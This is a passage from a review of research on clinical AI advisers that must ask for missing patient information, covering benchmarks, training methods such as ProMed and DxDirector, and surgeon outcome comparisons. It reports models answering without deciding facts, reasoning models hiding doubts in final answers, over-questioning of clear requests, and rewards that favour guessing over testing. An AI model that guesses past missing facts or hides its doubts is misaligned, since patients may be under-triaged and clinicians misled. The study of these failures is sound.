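With the noisy clinician, the methods lost accuracy mostly because they abstained, and abstentions counted as wrong. A cautious method can only leave the category open when the clinician doesn't know the deciding fact. Treating missing inputs as normal had the highest accuracy in this condition because it rarely involved asking, so it rarely got "I don't know" as an answer. It also under-triaged far more patients than any other method, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the most dangerous method.

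The code has a record of never answering early because it is designed not to give a category while more than one is possible. But it also depends on Haiku reading the note accurately. Haiku marked an unmentioned input as "absent" about 26 times in 1,200 cases, and Vera Zúñiga attributes most of its small loss of accuracy to these errors. In a few cases, the code presumably gave a category when the note left more than one possible.

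Another version asked the clinician to confirm important values when the model's confidence in its reading was below 90%. This required 18 confirmations and caught nine errors. Raising the threshold to 99% caught 19 errors but required 989 confirmations.

### What happens when missing means normal

MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation, treats findings that a note doesn't mention as absent or normal. In Vera Zúñiga's synthetic cases, this convention led to an early answer 40% of the time. Roughly four in five of those early answers were right, because any given abnormality is absent in most patients. A doctor who spot-checked them might see nothing wrong, yet about one patient in twelve ended up in too low a risk category.

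That figure may be too high for real notes. The synthetic notes left out normal and abnormal findings equally often, whereas doctors more often leave out normal ones. Suppose a fifth of patients have some abnormality. If notes omit it at random, a fifth of the gaps hide an abnormal finding. If doctors omit 40% of normal findings but only 5% of abnormal ones, the share is

(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 3%.

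The convention would then be wrong much less often, but it would be no safer when a troponin result is missing because nobody has done the test.

Vera Zúñiga also applied his method to 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Haiku classified only 52% of them as containing enough information to determine the category. The share varied greatly between calculators.

| Calculator | Reports that settle the category (%) | Correct if missing means normal (%) |
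|---|---|---|
| PERC | 90 | 94 |
| Cockcroft-Gault | 88 | 71 |
| CURB-65 | 49 | 82 |
| Wells | 19 | 81 |
| HEART | 13 | 22 |

PERC is easy to settle because a single positive finding makes the whole result positive. HEART depends partly on how suspicious a doctor finds the patient's story, which a case report may never state. The 52% therefore depends on the mix of calculators and is not an estimate for hospital notes in general. It also depends on which model judges the reports. In a smaller set of 20 HEART reports, Haiku judged that 60% settled the category, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can run on a laptop, judged that 30% did.

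The last column is harder to interpret. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the benchmark's category in 69% of all reports, which Vera Zúñiga presents as evidence against the convention. But the benchmark follows the same convention, so anyone who applied it and read the reports perfectly should match nearly every label. Much of the mismatch probably comes from Haiku and the benchmark's annotators reading the reports differently. For HEART, they agreed on only 73% of the inputs. For Cockcroft-Gault, the benchmark also uses a different rule for choosing the patient's weight.

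The labels also contain errors. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 mistakes in the benchmark's calculators, including one in the logic for HEART and one in a cut-off for CURB-65. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that audits found many of the original labels to be wrong, ambiguous or impossible to compute.

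When nobody can supply a missing fact, an adviser has options other than assuming it is normal. Vera Zúñiga recommends using the highest-risk category still possible, although with the noisy clinician this put about 10% to 13% of patients in too high a category. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a statistical alternative for SCORE2, a European calculator of the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and similar events. Its target users include women in midlife who know their age and body mass index but not their blood pressure or cholesterol. The method predicts a range of likely values for each missing measurement and uses these to calculate a range of risks instead of a single figure.

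### Why did this agent do so well?

In ClinDet-Bench, Watanabe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 gave a definite verdict in 23% to 43% of open cases, depending on the prompt. Vera Zúñiga's agent, with the ideal clinician, gave one in about 0.4% of open cases. Both tests used clinical scores, so the subject matter cannot explain much of the difference, but the tests also differed in at least four other ways.

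The agent was a newer model, and later models may be better at noticing missing information. It was also given the list of inputs, while the models in ClinDet-Bench had to recall it. Having a rule in the prompt can change results substantially. When Krohn-Grimberghe gave GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, the specification of each calculator, its accuracy on MedCalc-Bench rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Step-by-step guidance added only another 0.5 points. That experiment measured calculation, and the model had no one to ask for missing information.

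The agent could also ask questions, unlike the models in ClinDet-Bench. Being able to ask can't be enough by itself, since the models in MediQ mostly answered without asking. Finally, the agent had a calculator, which does the arithmetic and may also make missing facts easier to notice, because a model has to find a value for each input before running it.

Vera Zúñiga's design cannot separate these explanations because the agent had all four advantages in every run. To find out which mattered, he would have to remove the list, the option to ask and the calculator one at a time, and repeat the full test with an older model. Those tests would still miss how the advantages affect each other. For example, a list might help only a model that can ask about the items on it. Testing every combination of the four would take 16 versions of the experiment.

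The results for the code-based methods also provide little evidence about whether a small model would choose good questions itself, because code chooses the questions. With Qwen3.5-9B reading the notes, the code chose the correct category in 99.8% of cases, as often as it did with perfect readings. A hospital could therefore get good questions by having a small model read the notes and code choose what to ask.

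The notes may also have favored the agent. A Claude model wrote them, and Claude Opus 5.5 checked them against the hidden record before serving as the agent, so it was tested on notes it had already shown it could read. In a small comparison with notes written by Qwen, Vera Zúñiga estimated that the Claude model reading the notes gained 3.2 percentage points when its own family had written them (95% interval 0.4 to 6.4). On deliberately messy notes, the agent still scored 99.8%, compared with 98.6% for the code with Haiku. But Claude had written those notes too, and real notes are often less complete than the synthetic ones.

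### Choosing the question that best separates the possibilities

Most medical questions don't come with a score that lists the needed facts. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) built their list from a knowledge graph, a database that links diagnoses to symptoms. GPT-5.5 interprets the patient's message and words the questions, but a fixed program chooses what to ask.

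The program finds up to eight diagnoses that fit the patient's symptoms and gives them equal weight. It measures its uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ b(h) log₂ b(h),

where b(h) is the weight of diagnosis h. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce H the most on average. With eight equally weighted diagnoses, H is 3 bits. A symptom linked to four of them leaves four after either answer, which is 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. A symptom linked to only one diagnosis would settle the matter one time in eight but leave seven diagnoses otherwise. Its average gain is about 0.54 bits, so the program prefers the first question.

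Unlike the value-of-information rule in decision theory, this rule ignores consequences, so distinguishing between two mild throat infections counts as much as distinguishing indigestion from a heart attack. When a patient says they don't have a symptom, the program also drops every diagnosis linked to it, although many real patients lack a typical symptom of their illness.

Abbasian and colleagues tested the method on 1,034 synthetic cases with about half the symptoms hidden. The program could ask up to five questions before passing the case to one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows the average percentage of cases in which the model's first diagnosis was right, at three levels of detail.

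| Level of detail | Answering directly | After the program's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 79.1 | 89.5 |
| Group in the ICD disease classification | 35.4 | 79.5 |
| Exact name | 3.5 | 66.0 |

Much of the large gain in exact names may be due to wording. A diagnosis counted only if it matched the name in the record. Answering "viral sinusitis" every time would have been right in 29% of cases, more than any model that answered directly. After the questions, the models received a set of named diagnoses, with instructions to confirm the program's choice if it matched the evidence and, when several diagnoses remained, to prefer viral to bacterial sinusitis unless certain signs were present. Models that answered directly received neither the named diagnoses nor these instructions.

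The 10-point gain in broad categories is a more reliable measure of how much the questions helped, because it depends less on exact wording. A better comparison would have been to give the models the same list of diagnoses without asking any questions. Having the models rephrase the patient's message made little difference on average, as expected, since rephrasing adds no new facts.

The researchers also tested the program on 487 questions about whether a food was safe, with the patient's health condition removed. Accuracy was 0.8 to 10.5 points higher than when the models answered directly. According to the paper's methods section, the models that answered directly had been told the patient's condition, although the abstract says they answered the incomplete question. The program had to ask for the condition, so its success shows that it could recover the missing fact. Any advantage beyond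 that must have come from something else, such as the guidance on food and illness that it passed to the models.

It needed about six yes-or-no questions per case to do this. A single open question, such as "Do you have any health conditions or allergies?", might have been enough for many patients.

### When a list changes what a chatbot asks

*Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a list by using the same model throughout. Qwen3-14B interviewed volunteers who played the patients in 66 primary-care cases. A detailed prompt listed the topics to cover in order, from the main symptom to past illnesses, family history, smoking and alcohol. A minimal prompt told the model only to interview the patient, asking one question at a time. The researchers tested each prompt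 with the model's step-by-step "thinking" switched on and off.

Three physicians checked the transcripts against a list of relevant facts for each case. The table shows the average percentage of these facts that the model asked about.

| Prompt | Thinking | All facts | Past illness | Family history | Social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | On | 72.3 | 93.0 | 98.2 | 45.3 |
| Detailed | Off | 59.8 | 36.0 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
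| Minimal | On | 60.5 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 19.3 |
| Minimal | Off | 54.0 | 45.6 | 21.4 | 21.1 |

The detailed prompt raised overall coverage by 11.8 points with thinking on and by 5.8 with it off, but in the latter setting it reduced coverage of past illness, family history and social history. The prompt put these topics near the end, and each interview stopped after 15 turns, a limit the model didn't know about. Thawinwisan and colleagues report that without thinking, the model tended to stay on the topics the prompt emphasised early. An adviser with a long list and little time may therefore do better if the most important items come first.

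The items left off a list also matter. Under social history, the detailed prompt listed only smoking and alcohol, while the physicians' checklist included occupation and other aspects of the patient's life. Even the best version covered less than half of the social history facts. The researchers also tested Ubie, a commercial symptom checker that asks fixed multiple-choice questions. It covered 94.7% of the facts about past illness but only 3.6% of those about family history.

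## Training models to ask

Training changes the model itself, so it can help even when no one supplies a prompt or a list of facts. It may also be why models tend to answer too soon.

### Why training may favour answering

Developers usually train a chat model first to predict text, then to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then to write replies that people prefer (preference training). In preference training, people compare possible replies to the same message, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they chose. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions. The people comparing replies see only the model's next message, so they can judge a full answer but can't see the later exchange that would show whether a question was useful. They may therefore prefer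 a complete answer based on a guess.

Some developers add a training stage that rewards the model for reaching a known correct answer, as in a maths exam. Suppose the model gets 1 point for choosing the right option out of four and 0 for anything else. A blind guess scores 0.25 points on average and asking a question scores 0, so this reward never favours asking, even when information is missing.

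Kirichenko and colleagues have evidence on both ideas. They tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made it more likely to abstain correctly on most kinds of unanswerable question. But on questions that lacked a key fact, the kind that matter here, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. Abstention also fell after the final stage, which rewarded correct answers. The results therefore fit the explanation based on exam-style rewards better than the one based on preferences, at least for this model.

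The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should. They were worse even on maths and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason at greater length made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

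The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal recognition that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when to abstain also helped both the reasoning and the ordinary models abstain. Reasoning training had made the models less likely to abstain but apparently had not removed their ability to do so.

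Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and clinical results from 2026 are mixed. In ClinDet-Bench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recognised open cases about twice as often as DeepSeek-V3.2 under the base prompt, but o3-pro, another reasoning model, did little better than V3.2. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, so they can't confirm or overturn the earlier finding.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

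Zhang and co-authors' solution is to continue the conversation before deciding which reply was better. Their method has five steps.

1. A model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same request.
2. Simulated users, who each mean something different by the request, reply to every clarifying question.
3. A model reads each user's reply and gives that user a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question gets a score, which is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer's score is the share of users for whom it was right.
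5. Preference training teaches the model to favour the options with higher scores. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

In a hypothetical example, five people ask for the dose of a drug, and one of them has kidney disease. The standard dose is right for the other four, so answering directly scores 0.8. Asking about kidney disease first scores 1 if the model then adjusts the dose correctly. If the model ignores the reply, asking also scores 0.8, and the method prefers the direct answer in a tie. The method therefore rewards a question only if the model can use the answer. But the score measures only the share of people who get a correct answer, so an overdose counts the same as a wrong date in a history question.

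The researchers tested the method on factual questions that people had typed into Google, not on medical questions. The table shows F1 scores, which are lower when a system leaves out wanted answers or adds unwanted ones.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on ordinary preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
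| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained on later answers scored 4 to 6 points higher than models trained on ordinary preferences, so the training taught them to ask more useful questions. This gain doesn't show that ordinary preferences make models answer too soon, because both sets of models always asked a question.

The last row is more relevant to an adviser, which has to decide whether to ask at all. Preference training raised the share of requests on which the Llama 2 version asked a question from 12% to 56%. Its choices matched human judgments of which requests were ambiguous only slightly more often than asking at random at the same rate would have (53.7%, compared with 52.1%). It was better at identifying when its direct answer would be correct (61.9%, compared with 55.4% at random).

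### ALFA: training on the qualities of a good question

Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) applied preference training to medicine in *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions A Case Study in Clinical Reasoning*. Their method, ALFA, comes partly from the group behind MediQ. It breaks down a good question into six attributes drawn from research on psychology and clinical communication.

A question on any subject should be clear, focus on a specific piece of missing information, and be one the person can answer. For example, "Do you have a family history of breast cancer?" is more focused than "Has anyone in your family been sick?" A clinical question should also be medically accurate, help to tell possible diagnoses apart, and avoid leading the patient towards one of them.

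The researchers collected 24,263 follow-up questions from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people describe health problems and others, including doctors, reply. They took a sample of about 5,500 and had a large language model write a better and a worse version of each question, changing one attribute at a time and keeping the others the same. For each attribute, they paired the better version with the original, the better with the worse, and the original with the worse. Another model checked that each pair differed as intended, and the researchers dropped the 13.9% that failed, which left about 80,000 pairs.

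They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each attribute and averaged the copies into one. To test it, they put it into MediQ as the part that writes questions and left everything else unchanged. The 302 test cases were multiple-choice questions based on forum posts, which medical experts had checked. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

| Training of the question writer | 3B model | 8B model |
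|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| Imitating the forum's questions | 79.0 | 85.1 |
| Pairs marked only "better" or "worse" overall | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| ALFA | 87.8 | 88.1 |

ALFA's headline result is that training reduced the 8B model's diagnostic errors by 56.6%, from 83 to 36. Imitating the forum's questions alone reduced them to about 45, so the attributes and paired questions account for about nine of the 47 errors avoided. They made a larger difference to the 3B model.

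GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred ALFA's questions to those of the untrained models about 65% of the time. But preferred questions were not always more useful. With another way of combining the attributes, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's questions 98% of the time and medical experts did 86% of the time, yet accuracy was only 84.4%. Li and colleagues point out that the simulated patients can draw only on what the original posters revealed on the forum, so they may be unable to answer a better question than anyone asked there.

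When given all the available information, the system got 86.75% of cases right, slightly less than it did with ALFA's questions. The researchers see this as a sign of "emergent reasoning abilities", but the gap is only four cases and may be due to chance. The questions may also have given hints to the part of the system that chose the answer.

Removing the attribute about leading questions lowered the 3B model's accuracy the most, from 87.8% to 81.8%. This suggests that models need specific training to avoid questions that merely support a diagnosis they already favour. On MedQA cases, which were not used in training, the trained 3B models also generally matched or beat the version trained on overall quality.

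These results don't show that ALFA learned when to ask, because a separate part of MediQ made that decision and was the same in every comparison. ALFA's training data could not have taught it much about this either, since the researchers kept only forum threads in which someone had asked a follow-up question. To learn when a question is unnecessary, a model also needs examples where the right response is to answer.

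### ProMed: rewarding a question for the facts it brings

Reinforcement learning can train both decisions at once. The model holds whole conversations with a simulated patient, and training makes the kinds of conversation that earn high rewards more likely. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, give each conversation the reward

R = α × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + β × (total information gain of the questions),

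where α and β set how much each part counts. To measure a question's information gain, they split the patient's record into single facts and give each a weight. After every reply from the patient, the model summarises what it knows, and another model checks which facts the summary contains. The information gain is the total weight of the facts that are new.

The weights come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. The researchers add the facts to the model's prompt in many random orders and record how much each fact raises the log-probability of the right answer. A fact's Shapley value is its average increase across these orders. This credits facts that matter only in combination, which testing one fact at a time can miss.

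Suppose a question has four options and the record has three facts. Two of the facts together settle the answer but reveal nothing separately, and the third is irrelevant. Learning both useful facts raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 100%, a gain of ln 4, or 1.39. The useful facts share this equally, so each has a Shapley value of 0.69, and the irrelevant fact has a value of 0. ProMed then converts each value φ into a weight:

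weight = exp(φ) ÷ (sum of exp(φ) over all the facts).

The useful facts get weights of 0.4 each and the irrelevant one gets 0.2, so a question about the irrelevant fact earns half as much reward as a question about a useful one. The reward also does not penalize asking, so a model that can already answer correctly can earn more by continuing to ask. The value-of-information rule would give such a question no credit.

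Training starts with a search through possible conversations for ones that earn high rewards and end with the right answer. The model learns to imitate these, then trains further with reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues tested three small models on MedQA and on CMB, a Chinese medical exam. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest, Llama-3.1-8B. This model started with only the main complaint on MedQA and half the facts on CMB.

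| Method | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| MediQ's confidence check | 44.8 | 33.2 |
| Trained on correct answers, without conversations | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| The same, then rewarded for correct answers | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| The same, then rewarded for information too (ProMed) | 55.6 | 59.3 |

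The second row shows, as MediQ did, that an untrained model can do worse when a prompt encourages it to ask. Training reversed this effect. Rewarding information as well as correct answers added about 8 points on CMB but only 1 point on MedQA, which is within the margin of error.

*ProMed* reports an average relative gain of 54.45% over answering immediately. The smallest model's rise from 19% to 52% on CMB has a large influence on that average. Across the three models and two exams, the gains ranged from 3 to 33 percentage points.

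### Better questions or just more of them?

Training with ProMed on CMB only slightly changed how many questions the Llama model asked on the medical exams. It asked 4.4 per case on CMB, compared with 4.1 before training, and 3.7 on MedQA, compared with 4.0. Its accuracy on MedQA rose from 40.1% to 57.5%. The researchers also report that the model asked fewer questions as the share of facts supplied at the start rose from none to half. It seems to have learned to ask better questions or use the replies better, though some of the improvement may come from exam knowledge it gained in training.

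The results were worse outside medicine. Ding and colleagues tested the same model on Abg-CoQA, a collection of general questions about short texts. Some of the questions are too ambiguous to answer without clarification. The table shows how often each version asked for clarification. The last column gives d′, the measure of discrimination applied to ClinDet-Bench above, calculated from the published percentages by treating every error on a clear question as an unnecessary request.

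| Version | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 52 | 0.21 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 93 | 91 | 0.18 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 77 | 69 | 0.25 |
| ProMed | 80 | 66 | 0.42 |

ProMed was better than the other versions at telling incomplete questions from clear ones, but it was still poor at it, and much of the change came from asking more often. The paper calls this "occasional over-questioning", but the model asked for more information on about two-thirds of the clear questions. The researchers consider caution desirable in high-stakes work, but the extra questions would still be a nuisance to a doctor who had supplied everything the model needed.

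Transfer between the two exams was also uneven. Training on the Chinese exam greatly improved results on MedQA, but training on MedQA raised the score on the Chinese exam only from 44.5% to 45.5%.

One experiment went beyond diagnosis and tested whether the model trained on CMB could predict deaths and readmissions from 1,000 hospital records in MIMIC-IV, a large American database. Half of the laboratory tests and most of the clinical notes were hidden. Accuracy rose from 56.9% to 69.5% for deaths and from 41.6% to 76.2% for readmissions, while the version rewarded only for correct answers reached 59.9% and 50.4%. This is encouraging evidence that learning to look for information can carry over to a different task and kind of record. However, accuracy is an incomplete measure here because a model can score well by always predicting the more common outcome.

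When the trained model had to follow a standard order of topics for a medical interview, its accuracy fell by 6.6 points on CMB and 5.1 on MedQA, while the untrained model gained 7 points on MedQA. A hospital that adds a checklist to a model already trained to ask should therefore test the two together.

### DxDirector: a reward for fewer requests

ProMed rewards a model for gathering facts, whereas DxDirector-7B learns to ask for as little as possible. *DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which is designed to run a whole diagnosis, starting from a vague complaint in the patient's own words. At each step, the model identifies the next question to answer. It answers the question itself if medical knowledge or inference is enough. If the answer requires an examination, scan or blood test, it asks a physician to do one and report the result.

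The researchers trained Llama 2, an old and small model, first on medical texts and then on 10,178 worked examples. In the last stage, the model generated several possible next steps for the same case. The researchers gave higher rewards to steps that led to correct answers and, among equally correct ones, to those that needed fewer requests to physicians.

Penalising requests for tests discourages needless ones, but it can also favour guessing. If a patient has the most common illness, a model that guesses it without a test gives the same answer as one that checks, and scores higher. Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and each test subtracts 0.05. If the model's guess is right 97% of the time and a test always reveals the correct diagnosis, guessing scores 0.97 on average and testing scores 0.95. This reward favours guessing even if the other 3% of patients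 have a fatal illness. DxDirector's reward is based on correctness and workload, and the researchers rely on a separate model to flag dangerous cases so that a physician can take over.

They tested it on three sets of published cases, with GPT-4o playing the physician and supplying findings from the record. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Cases | DxDirector-7B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
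|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 36.2 | 24.1 | 32.1 |
| Difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 38.4 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Cases from many hospital departments | 63.5 | — | 47.3 |

DxDirector was more accurate than the other models but made fewer requests, about three per case compared with four to eight for the commercial models and nearly ten for the open medical models. This is good evidence that making more requests does not mean making better ones. However, the commercial models had only a prompt describing how to run the consultation, and all of them are now old.

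Xu and colleagues also report that 97% to 98% of DxDirector's requests were useful, meaning that the same test or examination appeared in the specialists' case report. This shows that the model asked for things doctors had also wanted, but not that each result affected the diagnosis or that the model asked for enough. It still got more than 60% of the rare and difficult cases wrong, and another test might have corrected some of those diagnoses.

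On the cases from many departments, DxDirector beat the other models in 14 of 17 departments, all except dermatology, plastic surgery and psychiatry. The researchers attribute this to how much those three specialties depend on seeing and talking to the patient. On rare diseases, it did worse than DeepSeek-V3 in urology and nephrology (kidney disease). It scored highest, at 50.9%, on open-ended US licensing questions that covered treatment and prevention as well as diagnosis. The worked examples used in training came from the same collection as these questions, so this is weaker evidence that its skill transfers.

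*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) tries to separate the effects a reward can have. It uses simplified simulators with a known best course of action to study which information an agent requests, when it stops, and what it does with the evidence. A single accuracy figure combines all three, so readers cannot tell from it whether DxDirector's mistakes came from stopping too soon.

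### From simulated patients to real ones

DxDirector's evaluation also included 160 real inpatients from a Chinese hospital, but the model never spoke to them. Instead, two GPT-4o agents used the records to replay what the patients and specialists had done. A GPT-4o agent then judged whether the model's diagnosis could replace the specialist's. It judged the diagnosis an adequate replacement in 75% of cardiovascular cases but in at most half of dermatology and general surgery cases. The 160 cases were spread over nine departments, so each percentage is based on about 18 patients on average. Physicians reviewed a tenth of the cases, and their ranking of the models was much the same as the one based on GPT-4o's judgments.

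Training usually depends on simulated patients too. *ResidencyRL* (2026) lists several other medical models trained this way, including Doctor-R1 and Baichuan-M2. When Ding and colleagues replaced their simulated patient with other language models and with patients who had different personalities, ProMed's accuracy hardly changed, which makes it less likely that ProMed had adapted to one simulator. But every simulated patient answered from a written record, and real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them.

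In *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 1,000 consultations, then rewarded it for accurate diagnoses, for obtaining information and for following rules such as asking one question at a time. They varied the limit on conversation length at random, so the model had to learn to work within different limits. They also tested the resulting model, DoctorAgent-RL, with real patients.

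In simulated consultations, DoctorAgent-RL averaged 53.9 out of 100 for its diagnoses and recommendations, higher than any other model tested. The version that had only imitated consultations asked the most questions but scored 6.5% lower. Feng and colleagues describe its questioning as mechanical, because it repeated sequences from the training data. Without the imitation stage, the model asked the fewest questions and scored 5.5% lower. In a blinded comparison of 100 consultations, human raters also gave the full version the highest marks for diagnostic accuracy, question quality and coverage of relevant information.

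With real patients, the trained model's diagnosis matched the correct one exactly in 70% of cases. The training therefore produced a model that can get useful information from people as well as from simulators. Some of these correct diagnoses may not be due to learning to ask, since some patients describe a common illness clearly in their first message. Measuring the effect of learning to ask would require having similar patients consult the same model before and after training.

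## Two surgeons: why a verdict needs case-mix data

The experiments so far mostly concern one patient at a time. A hospital manager who pastes in a table of operations and deaths is asking about a surgeon, so the missing facts concern hundreds of patients. In an invented example, surgeons A and B each performed 400 operations. 25 of A's patients died (6.25%), compared with 16 of B's (4%). The manager asks whether A is the worse surgeon and should stop operating.

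### Two breakdowns of the same totals

The outcome table doesn't show how ill the patients were. Suppose the hospital can sort them into a low-risk and a high-risk group. Both breakdowns below fit the totals.

| Patients | Surgeon A: deaths | Surgeon B: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 of 400 (6.25%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| First breakdown, low-risk | 1 of 100 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| First breakdown, high-risk | 24 of 300 (8%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
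| Second breakdown, low-risk | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Second breakdown, high-risk | 20 of 200 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

In the first breakdown, A has a lower death rate than B in both groups. Her overall rate is higher only because three-quarters of her patients were high-risk, compared with a quarter of his:

- A: 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 8% = 6.25%
- B: 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%

In the second breakdown, the surgeons had the same mix of patients and A did worse in both groups. A manager who stopped A from operating would lose the better surgeon under the first breakdown and the worse one under the second. In ClinDet-Bench's terms, the comparison is not determinable from the table.

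Statisticians call the reversal in the first breakdown Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, cite a real example, a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. The first succeeded in 83% of cases and the second in 78%. But the second treatment did better with both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because most of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat.

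The manager needs to know how many patients and deaths each surgeon had in each risk group. The hospital's overall death rate for each group would not help, because both breakdowns have 7 deaths among 400 low-risk patients and 34 among 400 high-risk patients.

### Observed and expected deaths

Risk adjustment compares surgeons after allowing for such differences. One method applies each surgeon's death rates to the same mix of patients. If half the patients were high-risk, the first breakdown would give A a rate of (1% + 8%) ÷ 2 = 4.5% and B a rate of (2% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 6%.

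The other common method compares a surgeon's deaths with the number expected if her patients had died at the average rate for their risk group. The two surgeons' pooled rates are 7 ÷ 400 = 1.75% for low-risk patients and 34 ÷ 400 = 8.5% for high-risk ones. In the first breakdown, this gives:

- A: 100 × 1.75% + 300 × 8.5% = 27.25 expected deaths, and 25 ÷ 27.25 = 0.92
- B: 300 × 1.75% + 100 × 8.5% = 13.75 expected deaths, and 16 ÷ 13.75 = 1.16

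A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than expected. In the second breakdown, each surgeon has 20.5 expected deaths, so A's ratio is 1.22 and B's is 0.78.

The pooled rates also show how different the surgeons' patients would have to be to explain the whole gap. High-risk patients die 6.75 percentage points more often than low-risk ones, and the surgeons' overall rates differ by 2.25 points. A's share of high-risk patients would therefore have to be about 33 percentage points higher than B's (2.25 ÷ 6.75 = 1/3). For instance, two equally skilled surgeons would have exactly these overall rates if two-thirds of A's patients and one-third of B's were high-risk. An adviser could include this in a conditional answer, and a manager may know roughly whether such a difference is likely.

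A breakdown by risk doesn't always show that one surgeon is better. Suppose A lost 4 of 100 low-risk patients and 21 of 300 high-risk ones, while B's results were as in the first breakdown. A would be worse with low-risk patients (4% against 2%) and better with high-risk ones (7% against 10%). With equal numbers of each, A's overall rate would be 5.5% and B's 6%, but if three-quarters of the patients were low-risk, A's would be 4.75% and B's 4%. The breakdown would be useful for deciding which patients each surgeon should treat.

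New York State has published adjusted results for heart surgery since the early 1990s. *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (New York State Department of Health, 2018) explains the method. Hospitals report about 40 characteristics of each patient, and the department uses the important ones to estimate each patient's probability of dying. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of deaths for a hospital or surgeon. The department divides observed deaths by expected deaths and multiplies the result by the statewide death rate to get a risk-adjusted rate. If we use the pooled rate of 5.125% instead of the statewide rate, the adjusted rates under the first breakdown are 4.7% for A and 6.0% for B.

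Adjusting for case mix also reversed the order of two real surgeons. *League tables and their limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) reproduces New York's figures for 17 surgeons who performed coronary bypass operations from 1990 to 1992. One surgeon lost 3.26% of 276 patients and another lost 2.52% of 436. The first had much sicker patients, with an expected death rate of 4.06% compared with 2.47%. After adjustment, the first surgeon's rate was 2.40% and the second's was 3.06%. But their 95% intervals overlap almost completely, so the adjusted order is no more certain than the unadjusted one.

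### How much could be chance?

Even with identical patients, two equally good surgeons would rarely have the same number of deaths. A standard test divides the difference between A's and B's raw rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

z = (0.0625 − 0.04) ÷ √(0.05125 × 0.94875 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 1.44.

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96. If the surgeons had the same underlying death rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

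The manager needs case-mix data to reach a fair verdict, but the data would not remove this uncertainty and may not be enough. With equal numbers of low- and high-risk patients, A's advantage in the first breakdown is 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, and her disadvantage in the second is 2.25 points with a standard error of 1.5. Neither difference is statistically significant. A's 1% death rate with low-risk patients is based on a single death, and one more would make it equal to B's.

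Many surgeons have far fewer than 400 operations on which to judge them. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, examined the figures England's National Health Service publishes for individual surgeons. The median surgeon performed 55 colon cancer operations over three years, and the national death rate was 3%. With 55 operations each, only about 20 of every 100 surgeons whose true death rate was 9% would stand out as worse than expected. Detecting 90 of every 100 would take more than 200 operations per surgeon. An unremarkable result is therefore weak evidence that a surgeon is safe, so an adviser should not tell the manager that B has been cleared.

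### A risk model for heart surgery

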